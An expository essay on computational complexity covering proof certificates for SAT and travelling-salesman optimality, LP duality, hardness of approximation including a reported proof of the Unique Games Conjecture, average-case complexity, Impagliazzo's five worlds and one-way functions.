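Checking the proof took about half as much computation as finding it. The proof file was too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte description of the cases instead. Regenerating the proof from this description takes about 13,000 CPU hours, and regenerating and checking it together take more than 80% of the original computation. The search also relied on experience in choosing how to split the problem, which the checker didn't need. With the solver's default splitting rules, the search would have taken roughly 300,000 CPU hours.

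The end of the argument is easy to follow. In every valid division of the first 7,824 numbers, 5,180 and 5,865 are in one part, and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since

$$5180^2 + 5865^2 = 625^2 + 7800^2 = 7825^2,$$

The whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two parts so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, meaning three numbers with a² + b² = c². Every such split puts 625 and 7,800 in one part and 5,180 and 5,865 in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 fits in neither part. The enormous computation is needed to show that no valid split places those four numbers differently. Heule, Kullmann and Marek ask whether a proof that people could read exists.

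Later formats have made checking simpler and more trustworthy. LRAT, introduced in 2017, lists with each new clause the earlier clauses that lead to the contradiction, so the checker no longer has to search for them. The checker can then be simple enough for a person to prove it correct with a computer's help. Marijn Heule used such a checker on a proof of about two petabytes, ten times the size of the Pythagorean one. The proof established that 160 is the largest $n$ for which the numbers from 1 to $n$ can be divided into five parts with no part containing two numbers and their sum.

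Other formats make some proofs much shorter. VeriPB, for example, uses inequalities between sums of 0–1 variables instead of clauses. For 11 pigeons and 10 holes, adding up the pigeon conditions shows that at least 11 of the variables are 1, and adding up the hole conditions shows that at most 10 are. But no format can give short proofs for all formulas unless NP equals coNP. Checking is fast only relative to the length of the proof, which may be too long to read.

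### From a good tour to the best one

In the travelling salesman problem, we look for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. We can check that a tour is shorter than $k$ by adding up the lengths of its links. Checking that it is the shortest requires showing that no other tour is shorter, and this problem is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because a shorter tour is a short proof that the given one isn't optimal.

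Deciding whether a given tour is the shortest is hard because a related graph problem is hard. Given a graph and a path that visits every vertex once, it is NP-complete to decide whether the graph also has a round trip that does so. Let the $n$ vertices be cities, with distance 1 between two cities if an edge joins them and 2 otherwise. If no edge joins the ends of the path, connecting them gives a tour of length $n + 1$. This tour is the shortest exactly when the graph has no such round trip.

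Proving that the shortest tour is exactly $k$ long requires both a tour of length $k$ and a proof that no shorter tour exists. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class DP for questions where the answer is yes exactly when a condition in NP and a condition in coNP both hold. Deciding whether the shortest tour has length exactly $k$ is among the hardest problems in DP.

For the five dinner guests, both parts are easy. Ada, Cleo and Eva make a party of three. No party can have four, because it can include at most one of Ada and Ben, at most one of Cleo and Dan, and Eva. In general, there may be no such pairing that proves the limit.

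An oracle for NP would let us compute the optimum by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. For the largest party among 100 guests, seven questions are enough. For a tour of 100 cities with distances of up to 20 digits, it can take 74. The number of questions needed for the size of the largest party grows like $\log n$, but Mark Krentel proved in 1988 that if the same were true of the shortest tour, P would equal NP. So unless P equals NP, two problems can be equally easy to check and both NP-complete as yes-or-no questions, yet differ in how hard it is to compute their best value.

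### When adding inequalities proves the optimum

Linear programming is the great exception among optimization problems. It asks for the largest value of a linear expression under linear constraints, for example:

$$\text{maximize } 3x + 2y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y \le 4,\quad x + 3y \le 6,\quad x \le 3,\quad x, y \ge 0.$$

The point $(3, 1)$ satisfies every constraint and gives 11. To see that nothing gives more, take twice the first constraint and add the third:

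$$2(x + y) + x \le 2 \cdot 4 + 3, \quad \text{so} \quad 3x + 2y \le 11.$$

The multipliers 2, 0 and 1 for the three constraints are a complete certificate of optimality. Other multipliers can give weaker bounds. For instance, multiplying the first constraint by 3 proves only that $3x + 3y$, and therefore $3x + 2y$, is at most 12.

Finding the best multipliers is itself a linear program, called the dual. Here we minimize $4u + 6v + 3w$ over non-negative $u$, $v$ and $w$ with $u + v + w \ge 3$ and $u + 3v \ge 2$, so that the left side of the combined constraint is at least $3x + 2y$. By the duality theorem, if the original problem has an optimum, the dual has the same optimal value. An optimal solution therefore always has a short proof that nothing is better, and Leonid Khachiyan's 1979 algorithm finds both the solution and the proof in polynomial time.

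This guarantee disappears if the variables must be whole numbers. Suppose four guests all dislike each other, so only one can come. Each guest gets a variable that is 1 if they come and 0 if they don't, and each pair gives a constraint such as $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. Adding all six constraints and dividing by three shows that at most two guests can come. No other combination of them proves a lower limit, because setting every variable to one half satisfies them all and gives a total of two. To prove the true limit, we need the extra inequality $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 \le 1$, which holds for every whole-number solution but not when every variable is one half. Such inequalities are called cuts, and an optimization program may need very many of them.

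### A certified tour of 85,900 cities

Cuts are the basis of the most successful method for the travelling salesman problem. Applegate, Bixby and colleagues (1998) trace it to George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson, who solved an instance with 49 cities in the 1950s. The method assigns each possible link between two cities a variable, which is 1 if the tour uses the link and 0 if not. Letting the variables take any value from 0 to 1 gives a linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on the length of every tour, and adding cuts raises that bound.

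For cities on a map, the multipliers have a geometric meaning. If four towns are at the corners of a rectangle 10 km long and 2 km wide, a tour around the edge is 24 km long. If we draw a disc with a radius of 1 km around each town, every tour has to enter each disc, reach its centre and leave again, which takes at least 2 km per disc, or 8 km in all. A strip 8 km wide separates the discs at one end from those at the other, and every tour crosses it at least twice, which adds at least 16 km. Every tour is therefore at least 24 km long, so none is shorter than the one around the edge. The radii and the width of the strip, or "moat", are a dual solution.

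On large maps, the bound usually stops a little below the length of the best known tour. The program then splits the problem into cases, such as tours that use a particular link and tours that don't, and finds a bound for each. The finished proof is a tree of cases with multipliers for every final branch.

The largest instance in a standard collection of challenge problems has 85,900 points and about 3.7 billion possible links. It comes from chip design at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* gives the length of the shortest tour as 142,382,641 units. University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900* puts the computing time at about 136 CPU years, spread over 14 months on otherwise idle computers.

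Checking the tour's length takes 85,900 additions. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) provides a program and data that together certify that the tour is optimal. The data record what the search found, so a checker can confirm the bounds without looking for good cuts or good ways to split the problem, though it still has to go through the whole proof. Just proving that an earlier tour of Sweden was the best possible took 84.8 CPU years, and according to the University of Waterloo page about it, a proof that people could check entirely by hand is unlikely ever to exist.

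### Local optimality

Showing that a solution is better than its immediate neighbours, rather than all others, is easy when it has few neighbours. The host who moves one guest at a time between two tables has only 100 moves to check for 100 guests. But a point in continuous space has infinitely many neighbours. Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved in 1987 that it can be NP-hard to decide whether a given point is a local minimum, even for a quadratic function with simple constraints. Panos Pardalos and Georg Schnitger proved a similar result in 1988.

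The dinner party shows how this can happen. Give the five guests non-negative variables $a$ to $e$, choose a number $k$, and let

$$f = k\,(a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2 + e^2 + 2ab + 2bc + 2cd + 2da) - (a + b + c + d + e)^2.$$

The four products stand for the four conflicts. At the origin $f = 0$, and multiplying all the variables by $t$ multiplies $f$ by $t^2$, so if $f$ is negative anywhere, it is also negative arbitrarily close to the origin. A 1965 theorem of Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus implies that $f$ is negative somewhere exactly when a peaceful party of more than $k$ guests exists. For $k = 2$, setting $a = c = e = t$ for Ada, Cleo and Eva and the other variables to 0 gives $f = 6t^2 - 9t^2 = -3t^2$, so the origin is not a local minimum. For $k = 3$ the origin is a local minimum, because no peaceful party has four guests.

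Proving that the origin is a local minimum is thus as hard as proving that no larger party exists. The usual calculus tests, which use slope and curvature, quickly settle the question for many other functions. They fail here because the function has zero slope at the origin and its curvature depends on the direction.

### Settling for a guarantee

If optimality is too hard to prove, we can instead prove that a solution is close to optimal. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. At the dinner party, it is a set of people whose absence leaves no conflicts. A simple algorithm picks a conflict, removes both people, and repeats until no conflicts remain. It might remove Ada and Ben, then Cleo and Dan. Any cover must include at least one person from each of these separate pairs, so at least two people must go. The pairs are therefore proof that the algorithm's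 four removals are at most twice the minimum. The minimum here is two, since removing Ben and Dan is enough.

Such guarantees depend on what we measure. The same solution has at most twice the minimum number of absences, but only one guest attends when three could have.

Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the vertices of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The host's two-table problem is an example if every clash counts as 1. Tossing a coin for each guest separates half of the clashing pairs on average. In the 1990s, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an algorithm that guarantees about 0.878 of the maximum on average. It represents each vertex by an arrow of length 1 and counts $(1 - \cos\theta)/2$ for an edge whose arrows are at angle $\theta$, which is 1 if they point in opposite directions and 0 if they coincide. Semidefinite programming, a generalisation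 of linear programming, finds arrows that make the total essentially as large as possible. A random plane through the origin then divides the arrows into two groups.

For three people who all dislike each other, the best arrows are 120 degrees apart, and each pair counts 0.75, for a total of 2.25. No arrows do better, because the squared length of their sum can't be negative. Every division into two tables is a special case in which the arrows point in only two opposite directions, so no division separates more than 2.25 pairs. The number of separated pairs is a whole number, and seating one person alone separates 2, so the maximum is 2. The random plane separates each pair with probability 120/180, so it also separates 2 pairs on average.

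An edge at an angle of $\theta$ degrees is separated with probability $\theta/180$. The ratio of this probability to the edge's count is smallest at about 134 degrees, where the probability is 0.742 and the count is 0.845, giving the constant 0.878.

For decades nobody knew whether any algorithm could improve on this number. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the usual ways of proving limits on approximation had not worked very well for problems such as Max-Cut and vertex cover. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that, if true, would settle the limits for both.

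A unique game is a set of constraints on pairs of variables, for example $x_1 - x_2 = 3$ in arithmetic modulo 7. The survey *Hardness of Approximation* explains that the games are called "unique" because a value for one variable in a constraint leaves exactly one value for the other. If all the constraints can hold together, a solution is easy to find by trying each of the seven values for one variable and working out the values that follow for the others. If only 99% can hold, this method fails, because one violated constraint can make all the values derived from it wrong. The Unique Games Conjecture is that, when variables can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which 99% of the constraints can hold from games in which at most 1% can, and likewise for any other margins, however small.

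OpenAI's proof, part of its release of 6 October 2026, gives a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the release that Lance Fortnow had Claude compile, states that for any fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1/2, the reduction turns satisfiable formulas into games in which at least a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the constraints can hold, and unsatisfiable ones into games in which at most a fraction $\delta$ can. The proof has a computer-checked version in Lean. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, identifies the proof's main new device as a gadget that adds noise to a larger set of values, chosen so that it rarely disturbs honest solutions but exposes a large class of dishonest ones.

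Many earlier theorems showed that a particular approximation is the best possible if the conjecture is true. These results now depend only on the assumption that P ≠ NP. The release also proves the limits for Max-Cut and vertex cover directly, using reductions from older results about probabilistically checkable proofs.

| Problem | Fast algorithms guarantee | NP-hard before | NP-hard now |
|---|---|---|---|
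| Max-Cut | about 0.878 of the maximum | more than 16/17, or about 0.941 | any fixed fraction above 0.878 |
| Vertex cover | twice the minimum | any factor below $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.414 | any fixed factor below 2 |

The consequences extend beyond these two problems. In 2008, Prasad Raghavendra had shown that, under the conjecture, a semidefinite program followed by a suitable rounding step is the best approximation method for every problem of satisfying as many constraints of a fixed kind as possible. According to Aaronson, it is now NP-hard to beat semidefinite programming even slightly for a whole range of optimization problems. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that the theorem doesn't bring a proof of P ≠ NP any closer. If P equals NP, all these optima are easy to compute.

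These limits apply to the worst graphs. On a particular graph, the semidefinite bound may prove that a solution is much closer to the optimum, as it did for the three people. Restricted families of graphs can also have better guarantees. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for graphs in which no vertex has more than $d$ edges. It improves on 0.878 by at least a constant times $1/(d \log d)$. The paper also shows that no fast algorithm can improve on 0.878 by more than about $(\log^2 d)/d$, given the Unique Games theorem and assuming that randomized algorithms can't solve NP-complete problems quickly. Raghavendra had conjectured that a much larger gain, of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, was possible.

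Graph colouring is hard to approximate, even very loosely. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026), in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, prove that for every fixed $k$ it is NP-hard to colour a graph with $k$ colours, even if three are known to be enough. Checking a colouring with three colours takes one pass over the edges, but unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can colour every three-colourable graph with even a thousand colours.

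## Hardness on typical instances

A proof that P ≠ NP would establish almost nothing about the instances people meet in practice. It would show that every fast algorithm for SAT fails on infinitely many formulas, since a finite number of failures could be fixed by storing the correct answers. But those formulas could be as rare as one of each size.

A problem can be NP-complete and still be easy on typical instances. Hirahara (2021), in *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions*, observes that the hard instances come from reductions and may look nothing like those that arise in practice. For example, deciding whether a graph has a path that visits every vertex exactly once is NP-complete. But if a coin toss decides whether each edge is present, there are so many such paths that an algorithm can find one in linear time on average.

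### Levin's definition

Which instances are typical depends on how the instances are generated. A distributional problem is a decision problem together with a probability distribution $D_n$ on its instances for each size $n$. For the dinner party, we could toss a coin for each pair of guests to decide whether they get along. Researchers usually consider samplable distributions, meaning those from which a fast randomized algorithm can generate instances. Bogdanov and Trevisan suggest in their survey *Average-Case Complexity* (2008) that any distribution that occurs in nature should be samplable.

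Some such restriction is necessary, because Leonid Levin found a distribution under which a problem that is easy on average is also easy in the worst case. It gives a string $x$ a probability of about $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. If an algorithm fails on any instance of size $n$, the first such instance has a very short description, "the first instance of size $n$ on which this algorithm fails". Its probability is therefore only polynomially small, so an algorithm that fails with a lower probability than that cannot fail on any instance of size $n$.

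Mean running time is a poor measure of average difficulty because one extremely rare instance can dominate it. Suppose an algorithm takes $n^2$ steps on every $n$-bit instance except one, on which it takes $2^n$. For $n = 100$, the mean is about 10,001 steps. If moving the algorithm to a different kind of machine squares its running time, the exceptional instance takes $4^n$ steps and the mean jumps to about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, although the chance of meeting that instance is still one in $2^{100}$. The median has the opposite fault, because it can be small even if the algorithm takes exponential time on 30% of instances.

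Levin's 1986 definition requires slower instances to be correspondingly rarer. An algorithm with running time $t(x)$ is polynomial on average if there are a polynomial $p$ and a constant $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, for every $n$ and $T$,

$$\Pr_{x \sim D_n}[t(x) \ge T] \le \frac{p(n)}{T^{\varepsilon}}.$$

With $p(n) = n^2$ and $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the algorithm with one bad instance passes this test both before and after the squaring, while the algorithm that is slow on 30% of instances fails it.

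In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) interprets the definition as a contest between someone who poses problems and someone who solves them. To find an instance that takes $T$ steps, the poser has to sample about $T^{\varepsilon}/p(n)$ instances, so the poser's advantage is at most polynomial. In *Average Case Complexity, Revisited*, Goldreich suggests that "typical-case complexity" might be a better name for the theory.

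In an equivalent definition, we choose a failure rate $\delta$. The algorithm must run in time polynomial in $n/\delta$ and may answer "don't know" on at most a fraction $\delta$ of instances, but it must never give a wrong answer. A weaker definition also allows wrong answers on that fraction.

Levin also found a hardest distributional problem, essentially the artificial NP-complete problem about programs and time limits from the section on NP, with the program and its input chosen at random. Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990 that if this problem is easy on average, so is every NP problem under every samplable distribution. But according to Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey, the theory gives little information about natural problems with natural distributions, such as 3-SAT with random clauses. Most of the evidence about those problems comes from experiments and from limits on particular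 methods.

### Easy and hard formulas

Clause-learning SAT solvers routinely solve formulas with millions of variables from checking chip designs and software. In these formulas, setting a few variables often forces the values of many others, and one learned clause can rule out a vast number of assignments. Nobody can fully explain why solvers that get stuck on small pigeonhole formulas do so well on these. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Lance Fortnow predicts that the algorithm that refuted ETH will never beat these solvers.

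To generate a random formula, we choose three variables for each clause and negate each with probability one half. Experiments in the early 1990s found that formulas with few clauses per variable are nearly always satisfiable and easy to solve, while those with many are nearly always unsatisfiable. The change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is sharp and comes at about 4.27 clauses per variable. Solvers take longest near that ratio.

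A rough calculation explains why there is a change. Any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, so a formula with $n$ variables and $rn$ clauses has on average

$$2^n \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{rn}$$

satisfying assignments. This tends to zero once $r$ is above about 5.19, so nearly all large formulas beyond that ratio are unsatisfiable. The actual change comes earlier because a minority of formulas have huge numbers of satisfying assignments, which inflate the average. With 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is about 220,000, but only around half the formulas have any.

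Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that random formulas with a fixed, sufficiently high ratio of clauses to variables almost always need exponentially long resolution refutations. A clause-learning solver therefore needs exponential time to show that they are unsatisfiable. Other kinds of methods could still be faster. Survey propagation, a method from statistical physics, finds satisfying assignments for random formulas with a million variables at a ratio of 4.2, which is close to the threshold. Bogdanov and Trevisan report in their survey that random SAT is widely believed to be hard for some ratios, but they report no theorem that supports this belief.

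Planted clique is another candidate for a problem that is hard on average. We start with a random graph in which a coin toss decides each edge, then choose $k$ vertices and add every missing edge between them. The task is to find those vertices. With a million vertices, each has about 500,000 neighbours, give or take 500. If $k = 10{,}000$, each planted vertex gains about 5,000 neighbours, so picking the $k$ vertices with the most neighbours finds the clique. If $k = 100$, the gain is only about 50, which is too small to distinguish from random variation. An exhaustive search would still find the clique, because the random graph alone almost never contains one of even 40 vertices.

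More refined algorithms find the planted clique when $k$ is at least proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for much smaller cliques. The problem can't be exponentially hard, because trying all groups of about $2\log_2 n$ vertices takes only $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps. Whoever generates a planted clique instance also knows a solution to it, unlike with random 3-SAT.

### From the worst case to random matrices

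If the permanent is hard to compute in the worst case, it is also hard on random instances. The proof uses random self-reduction, which solves any given instance by solving random ones. Richard Lipton pointed out in 1991 that this works for the permanent of an $n \times n$ matrix modulo a prime $p > n + 1$.

Suppose a fast program gives the right permanent for all but a fraction $1/(3(n+1))$ of $n$-by-$n$ matrices, and we want the permanent of a matrix $M$ on which it may fail. We choose a random matrix $R$ and run the program on

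$$M + R,\quad M + 2R,\quad \ldots,\quad M + (n+1)R.$$

Each of these matrices is uniformly random on its own, because adding a random multiple to $M$ hides $M$ completely. The program is therefore correct on all $n + 1$ of them with probability at least 2/3.

The permanent of $M + tR$ is a sum of products of $n$ entries, each linear in $t$, so it is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n$. Its values at $n + 1$ points determine it, and its value at $t = 0$ is the permanent of $M$. Repeating the procedure with new choices of $R$ and taking the most common answer makes an error as unlikely as we want.

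Here is an example modulo 7, where $M$ has rows 1, 1 and 0, 1, and $R$ has rows 2, 3 and 1, 5:

| $t$ | Rows of $M + tR$ modulo 7 | Permanent modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 4 and 1, 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 5, 0 and 2, 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 0, 3 and 3, 2 | 2 |

For any polynomial of degree at most 2, $f(0) = 3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3)$. This gives $3 - 18 + 2 = -13$, which is 1 modulo 7, the permanent of $M$.

So if no fast randomized algorithm can compute the permanent of every 100-by-100 matrix, then none can compute it correctly for more than 302 out of every 303 such matrices. Strictly, the claim is about $n$-by-$n$ matrices as $n$ grows. Similar methods work for some complete problems in much larger classes, such as the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

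### Why the method fails for NP-complete problems

Nobody has found a reduction like this for an NP-complete problem, and there is good reason to think none exists. A self-corrector turns an algorithm that is right on most instances into one that is right on all of them. In *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006) prove that if an NP-complete problem has a non-adaptive self-corrector for some samplable distribution, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. A non-adaptive self-corrector chooses all its questions before seeing any answers, as the permanent's does.

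Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow had reached the same conclusion in 1993 for methods whose questions each look like random instances. Suppose SAT had such a method, and a prover wanted to convince a verifier that a formula was unsatisfiable. The verifier could run the method many times to generate questions, and the prover could supply a certificate for each question whose answer is yes. The prover can't fake a certificate, but could withhold one to make a "yes" look like a "no". If the verifier knows that 40% of random instances are satisfiable, it should receive about 400 certificates for every 1,000 questions, and it can reject the proof if far fewer arrive. Few theorists believe the consequence, which is that unsatisfiable formulas would have short proofs, checkable by a verifier that is given one extra number for each size, the fraction of random instances that are satisfiable.

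These theorems do not rule out adaptive methods or methods that use the average-case algorithm as more than an oracle. Hirahara (2018), in *Non-black-box Worst-case to Average-case Reductions within NP*, gave a method of the second kind, which relies on the algorithm being fast. The problem is to estimate the length $k$ of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. If this problem is easy on average, a randomized algorithm can estimate $k$ for every string with an error of about $\sqrt{k}$. Proving that this estimation is NP-hard would show that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, they are also hard on average.

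Hirahara's 2021 paper applies to whole classes. If every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then each can be solved on every instance in $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ steps. For NP alone, the paper needs to assume both that every problem in NP is easy on average and that one can quickly predict how long the average-case algorithm will take on a given instance. The bound comes from composing the average-case algorithm with itself about $\log n$ times. It is still far from polynomial. For $n = 1000$, ignoring constants, it reduces $2^{1000}$ steps to about $2^{100}$.

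The refutation of ETH doesn't make these theorems vacuous. Here $n$ is the length of the instance in bits, and a 3-SAT formula with $m$ variables and about as many clauses takes about $m \log m$ bits to write down, so even brute force runs within the $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ bound. Hirahara's candidate for a harder problem is finding the smallest circuit that computes a given table of values. Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm applies to $k$-SAT and not to NP problems in general.

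*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) characterizes when average-case and worst-case hardness coincide for the polynomial hierarchy. It considers the problem of distinguishing strings that a short program can print in $t$ steps from strings that no slightly longer program can print even with more time, where the programs may use random bits and an oracle from the hierarchy. If "more time" means a polynomial in $t$, this problem is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average. If it means only $t$ plus a polynomial in the string's length, the problem is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. The two kinds of hardness therefore coincide if and only if a fast algorithm for the first version of the problem implies one for the second. The paper also proves that no relativizing argument can establish this implication.

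### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Since these questions are open, Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in. He illustrated them with Professor Grouse, the teacher who asked the young Gauss to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Grouse wants revenge, so he looks for a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer he can later show to the class.

| World | What is true there | What we can check quickly | Solving typical instances | Cryptography |
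|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly | Solutions and optimality | Fast, as are all others | None |
| Heuristica | NP is hard in the worst case but easy on average | Solutions, and optimality in typical cases | Fast | None of practical use |
| Pessiland | NP is hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Solutions | Slow for some problems | None |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography doesn't | Solutions | Slow for some problems | Signatures, and private messages between people who already share a secret |
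| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Solutions | Slow for some problems | Private messages between strangers too |

Russell Impagliazzo's "A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity" describes possible worlds in which a teacher, Grouse, tries to set problems that his student Gauss can't solve but whose answers are easy to check. In Algorithmica, where P = NP, Gauss can solve all such problems. In Heuristica, some problems are hard, but Grouse might need a week to find one that takes Gauss more than a day.

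Even so, Heuristica could be much less comfortable than Algorithmica. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes time $T$ to think up and $2T$ to solve, the second has taken $3T$ to reach, so it takes another $6T$ to solve. The total triples with each problem, so 20 problems take about $3.5 \times 10^9\,T$. Designing the smallest possible circuit could also remain hard, because an algorithm that checks most circuits correctly may fail on the smallest ones, which are unusual.

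Impagliazzo considers Pessiland the worst possibility. Grouse can pose problems there that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Any method that generates a problem along with its solution turns random bits into a problem. Pessiland has no one-way functions, so Gauss could usually work back from the problem to random bits that could have produced it, and read off a solution. For planted clique, he would work back from the graph to suitable coin tosses. In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, and Grouse can pose problems that he can answer and Gauss can't. In Cryptomania, Grouse and his favourite pupil can even agree on a problem in front of Gauss, and both will know the answer while Gauss can't find it.

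Impagliazzo thought in 1995 that the real world looked most like Cryptomania. Nobody has since ruled out any of the five.

### Optiland

Fortnow uses the name Optiland for the world we seem to be heading toward, where people get most of the benefits of P = NP but keep cryptography, which they would lose if P actually equalled NP. In a 2020 post on Computational Complexity, he pointed to machine translation, protein structure prediction and the shortest tour of nearly 50,000 British pubs, none of which had done much to break codes.

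Optiland is consistent with the theory because the useful instances and the cryptographic ones come from different distributions. One reader of the post commented that cryptographers choose numbers because they are hard to factor, while nobody built the pubs to make the tour hard. Another added that an approximate answer is useful for tours but not for factoring. Optiland's methods can also fail on the next instance, so they lack the guarantee that P = NP would give.

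In 2022 Fortnow thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs and verifying them. By November 2026, he had written that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs themselves within five years. He now sees few practical problems that still need P = NP, and asks what, apart from breaking codes, it would let us do that we can't do already.

*Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) warns that AI's skill at mathematics could threaten cryptography, because almost none of the problems cryptography relies on have been proved hard.

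## One-way functions and cryptography

The simplest of the unproved assumptions behind cryptography is that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. A well-run website, for example, stores $f(x)$ instead of each password $x$. When somebody logs in, it applies $f$ to whatever they type and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who steals the list still has to find an input that gives the right output.

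Formally, $f$ is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it and, for every randomized polynomial-time algorithm $A$, the probability

$$\Pr_{x \in \{0,1\}^n}\left[\,f(A(1^n, f(x))) = f(x)\,\right]$$

is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. The string $1^n$ consists of $n$ ones. It tells $A$ how long $x$ was and allows it time polynomial in $n$, even if $f(x)$ is very short.

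$A$ doesn't have to find $x$ itself, because any input with the same output would also open the account. The function that sends every string to 0 hides $x$ completely, but it isn't one-way, since every string is a correct answer.

### Hard problems that come with their answers

Inverting $f$ is an NP search problem, because checking a proposed input takes only one evaluation of $f$. If P equalled NP, this problem would be easy, so one-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP is enough to guarantee that they exist. In two of Impagliazzo's hypothetical worlds, Heuristica and Pessiland, P ≠ NP but there are no one-way functions, and neither world has been ruled out.

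One-way functions require not only hard problems but also a way to generate hard instances together with their solutions. With a one-way function, we do this by choosing $x$ first and then computing $f(x)$, whereas generating a random 3-SAT formula doesn't give us a solution to it.

We could choose an assignment first and keep only the random clauses that it satisfies, but this can make the formula much easier to solve. Seven patterns of true and false terms satisfy a three-term clause, and any given term is true in four of them. If a variable appears in 1,000 clauses, its chosen value therefore makes its term true in about 571 of them and false in about 429. With that many clauses per variable, setting each variable to the value that makes most of its terms true recovers nearly the whole assignment.

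### Multiplication and Yao's amplification

The best-known candidate for a one-way function is multiplication. Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a few seconds. To recover the factors by trial division, we would divide 8,633 by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, succeeding only at the 24th prime, 89.

If the inputs aren't prime, the product is often easier to factor. For instance, 88 × 96 is 8,448, and dividing out small primes quickly gives $2^8 \times 3 \times 11$, which we can regroup into 88 and 96. Only about one number in 693 below $2^{1000}$ is prime, so both inputs are prime for about one pair in 480,000. Even if nobody can factor products of two large primes, an algorithm might invert multiplication on all the other pairs.

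A function $f$ is weakly one-way if, for some polynomial $p$, every fast algorithm has probability at least $1/p(n)$ of failing to invert it. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 how to build a strong one-way function from a weak one. The new function takes $m$ separate inputs and applies $f$ to each, so an attacker has to invert all $m$ outputs. If every fast algorithm fails on at least 1% of inputs to $f$, an attacker who works on each output separately succeeds with probability at most $0.99^m$, which is 0.37 for $m = 100$ and about $2 \times 10^{-44}$ for $m = 10{,}000$.

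An attacker might do better by looking at all the outputs together, so the proof has to cover that too. Suppose some algorithm inverts all 10,000 outputs with probability $\varepsilon$. To invert a single output $f(x)$, we can place it among 9,999 outputs we made ourselves and run the algorithm, trying every position many times. Call $x$ hard if a single run succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon/20{,}000$ at every position. Runs that include a hard input then contribute at most $10{,}000 \times \varepsilon/20{,}000 = \varepsilon/2$ to the algorithm's success probability, so at least $\varepsilon/2$ comes from runs without one.

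If 0.5% of inputs were stubborn, a run would contain none of them with probability only $0.995^{10{,}000}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{-22}$. So unless $\varepsilon$ is below about $3.4 \times 10^{-22}$, fewer than 0.5% of inputs are stubborn, and repeated attempts invert $f$ on more than 99% of inputs, which contradicts our assumption about $f$.

In practice, cryptographers avoid the extra copies by choosing large random primes in the first place.

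### Hidden bits and pseudorandom generators

A one-way function can reveal part of its input. If $f$ is one-way, so is the function that takes two strings $u$ and $v$ of equal length and outputs $u$ next to $f(v)$, although it reveals half of its input. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that every one-way function $f$ hides a certain bit $b$, which depends on the input $x$ and a random string $r$ of the same length. The bit is 1 if $x$ has an odd number of 1s in the positions where $r$ has a 1, and 0 otherwise. For $x = 1011$ and $r = 0110$, the relevant bits of $x$ are 0 and 1, so $b = 1$. No fast algorithm given $f(x)$ and $r$ can predict $b$ noticeably better than a coin toss.

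To see why, suppose a predictor were always right, and it output 1 for $r = 0110$ and 0 for $r = 1110$. The two strings differ only in their first bit, so the first bit of $x$ must be 1. We could find the other bits the same way and so invert $f$. If the predictor is right for 90% of strings $r$, both outputs are right at least 80% of the time, so a majority vote over many choices of $r$ still works. If it is right for only 51%, both outputs might be right only 2% of the time.

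Goldreich and Levin guess one of the two answers, so each vote needs only one from the predictor. If $x$ has 100 bits, we choose 19 random strings and guess the value of $b$ for each. Adding strings modulo 2 also adds their values of $b$, so the 19 guesses give the values for all 524,287 combinations of the strings. If the guesses are right, a predictor with 51% accuracy is enough to recover $x$ at least half the time. We don't know which guesses are right, so we try all 524,288 possible sets and check each resulting $x$ by computing $f$.

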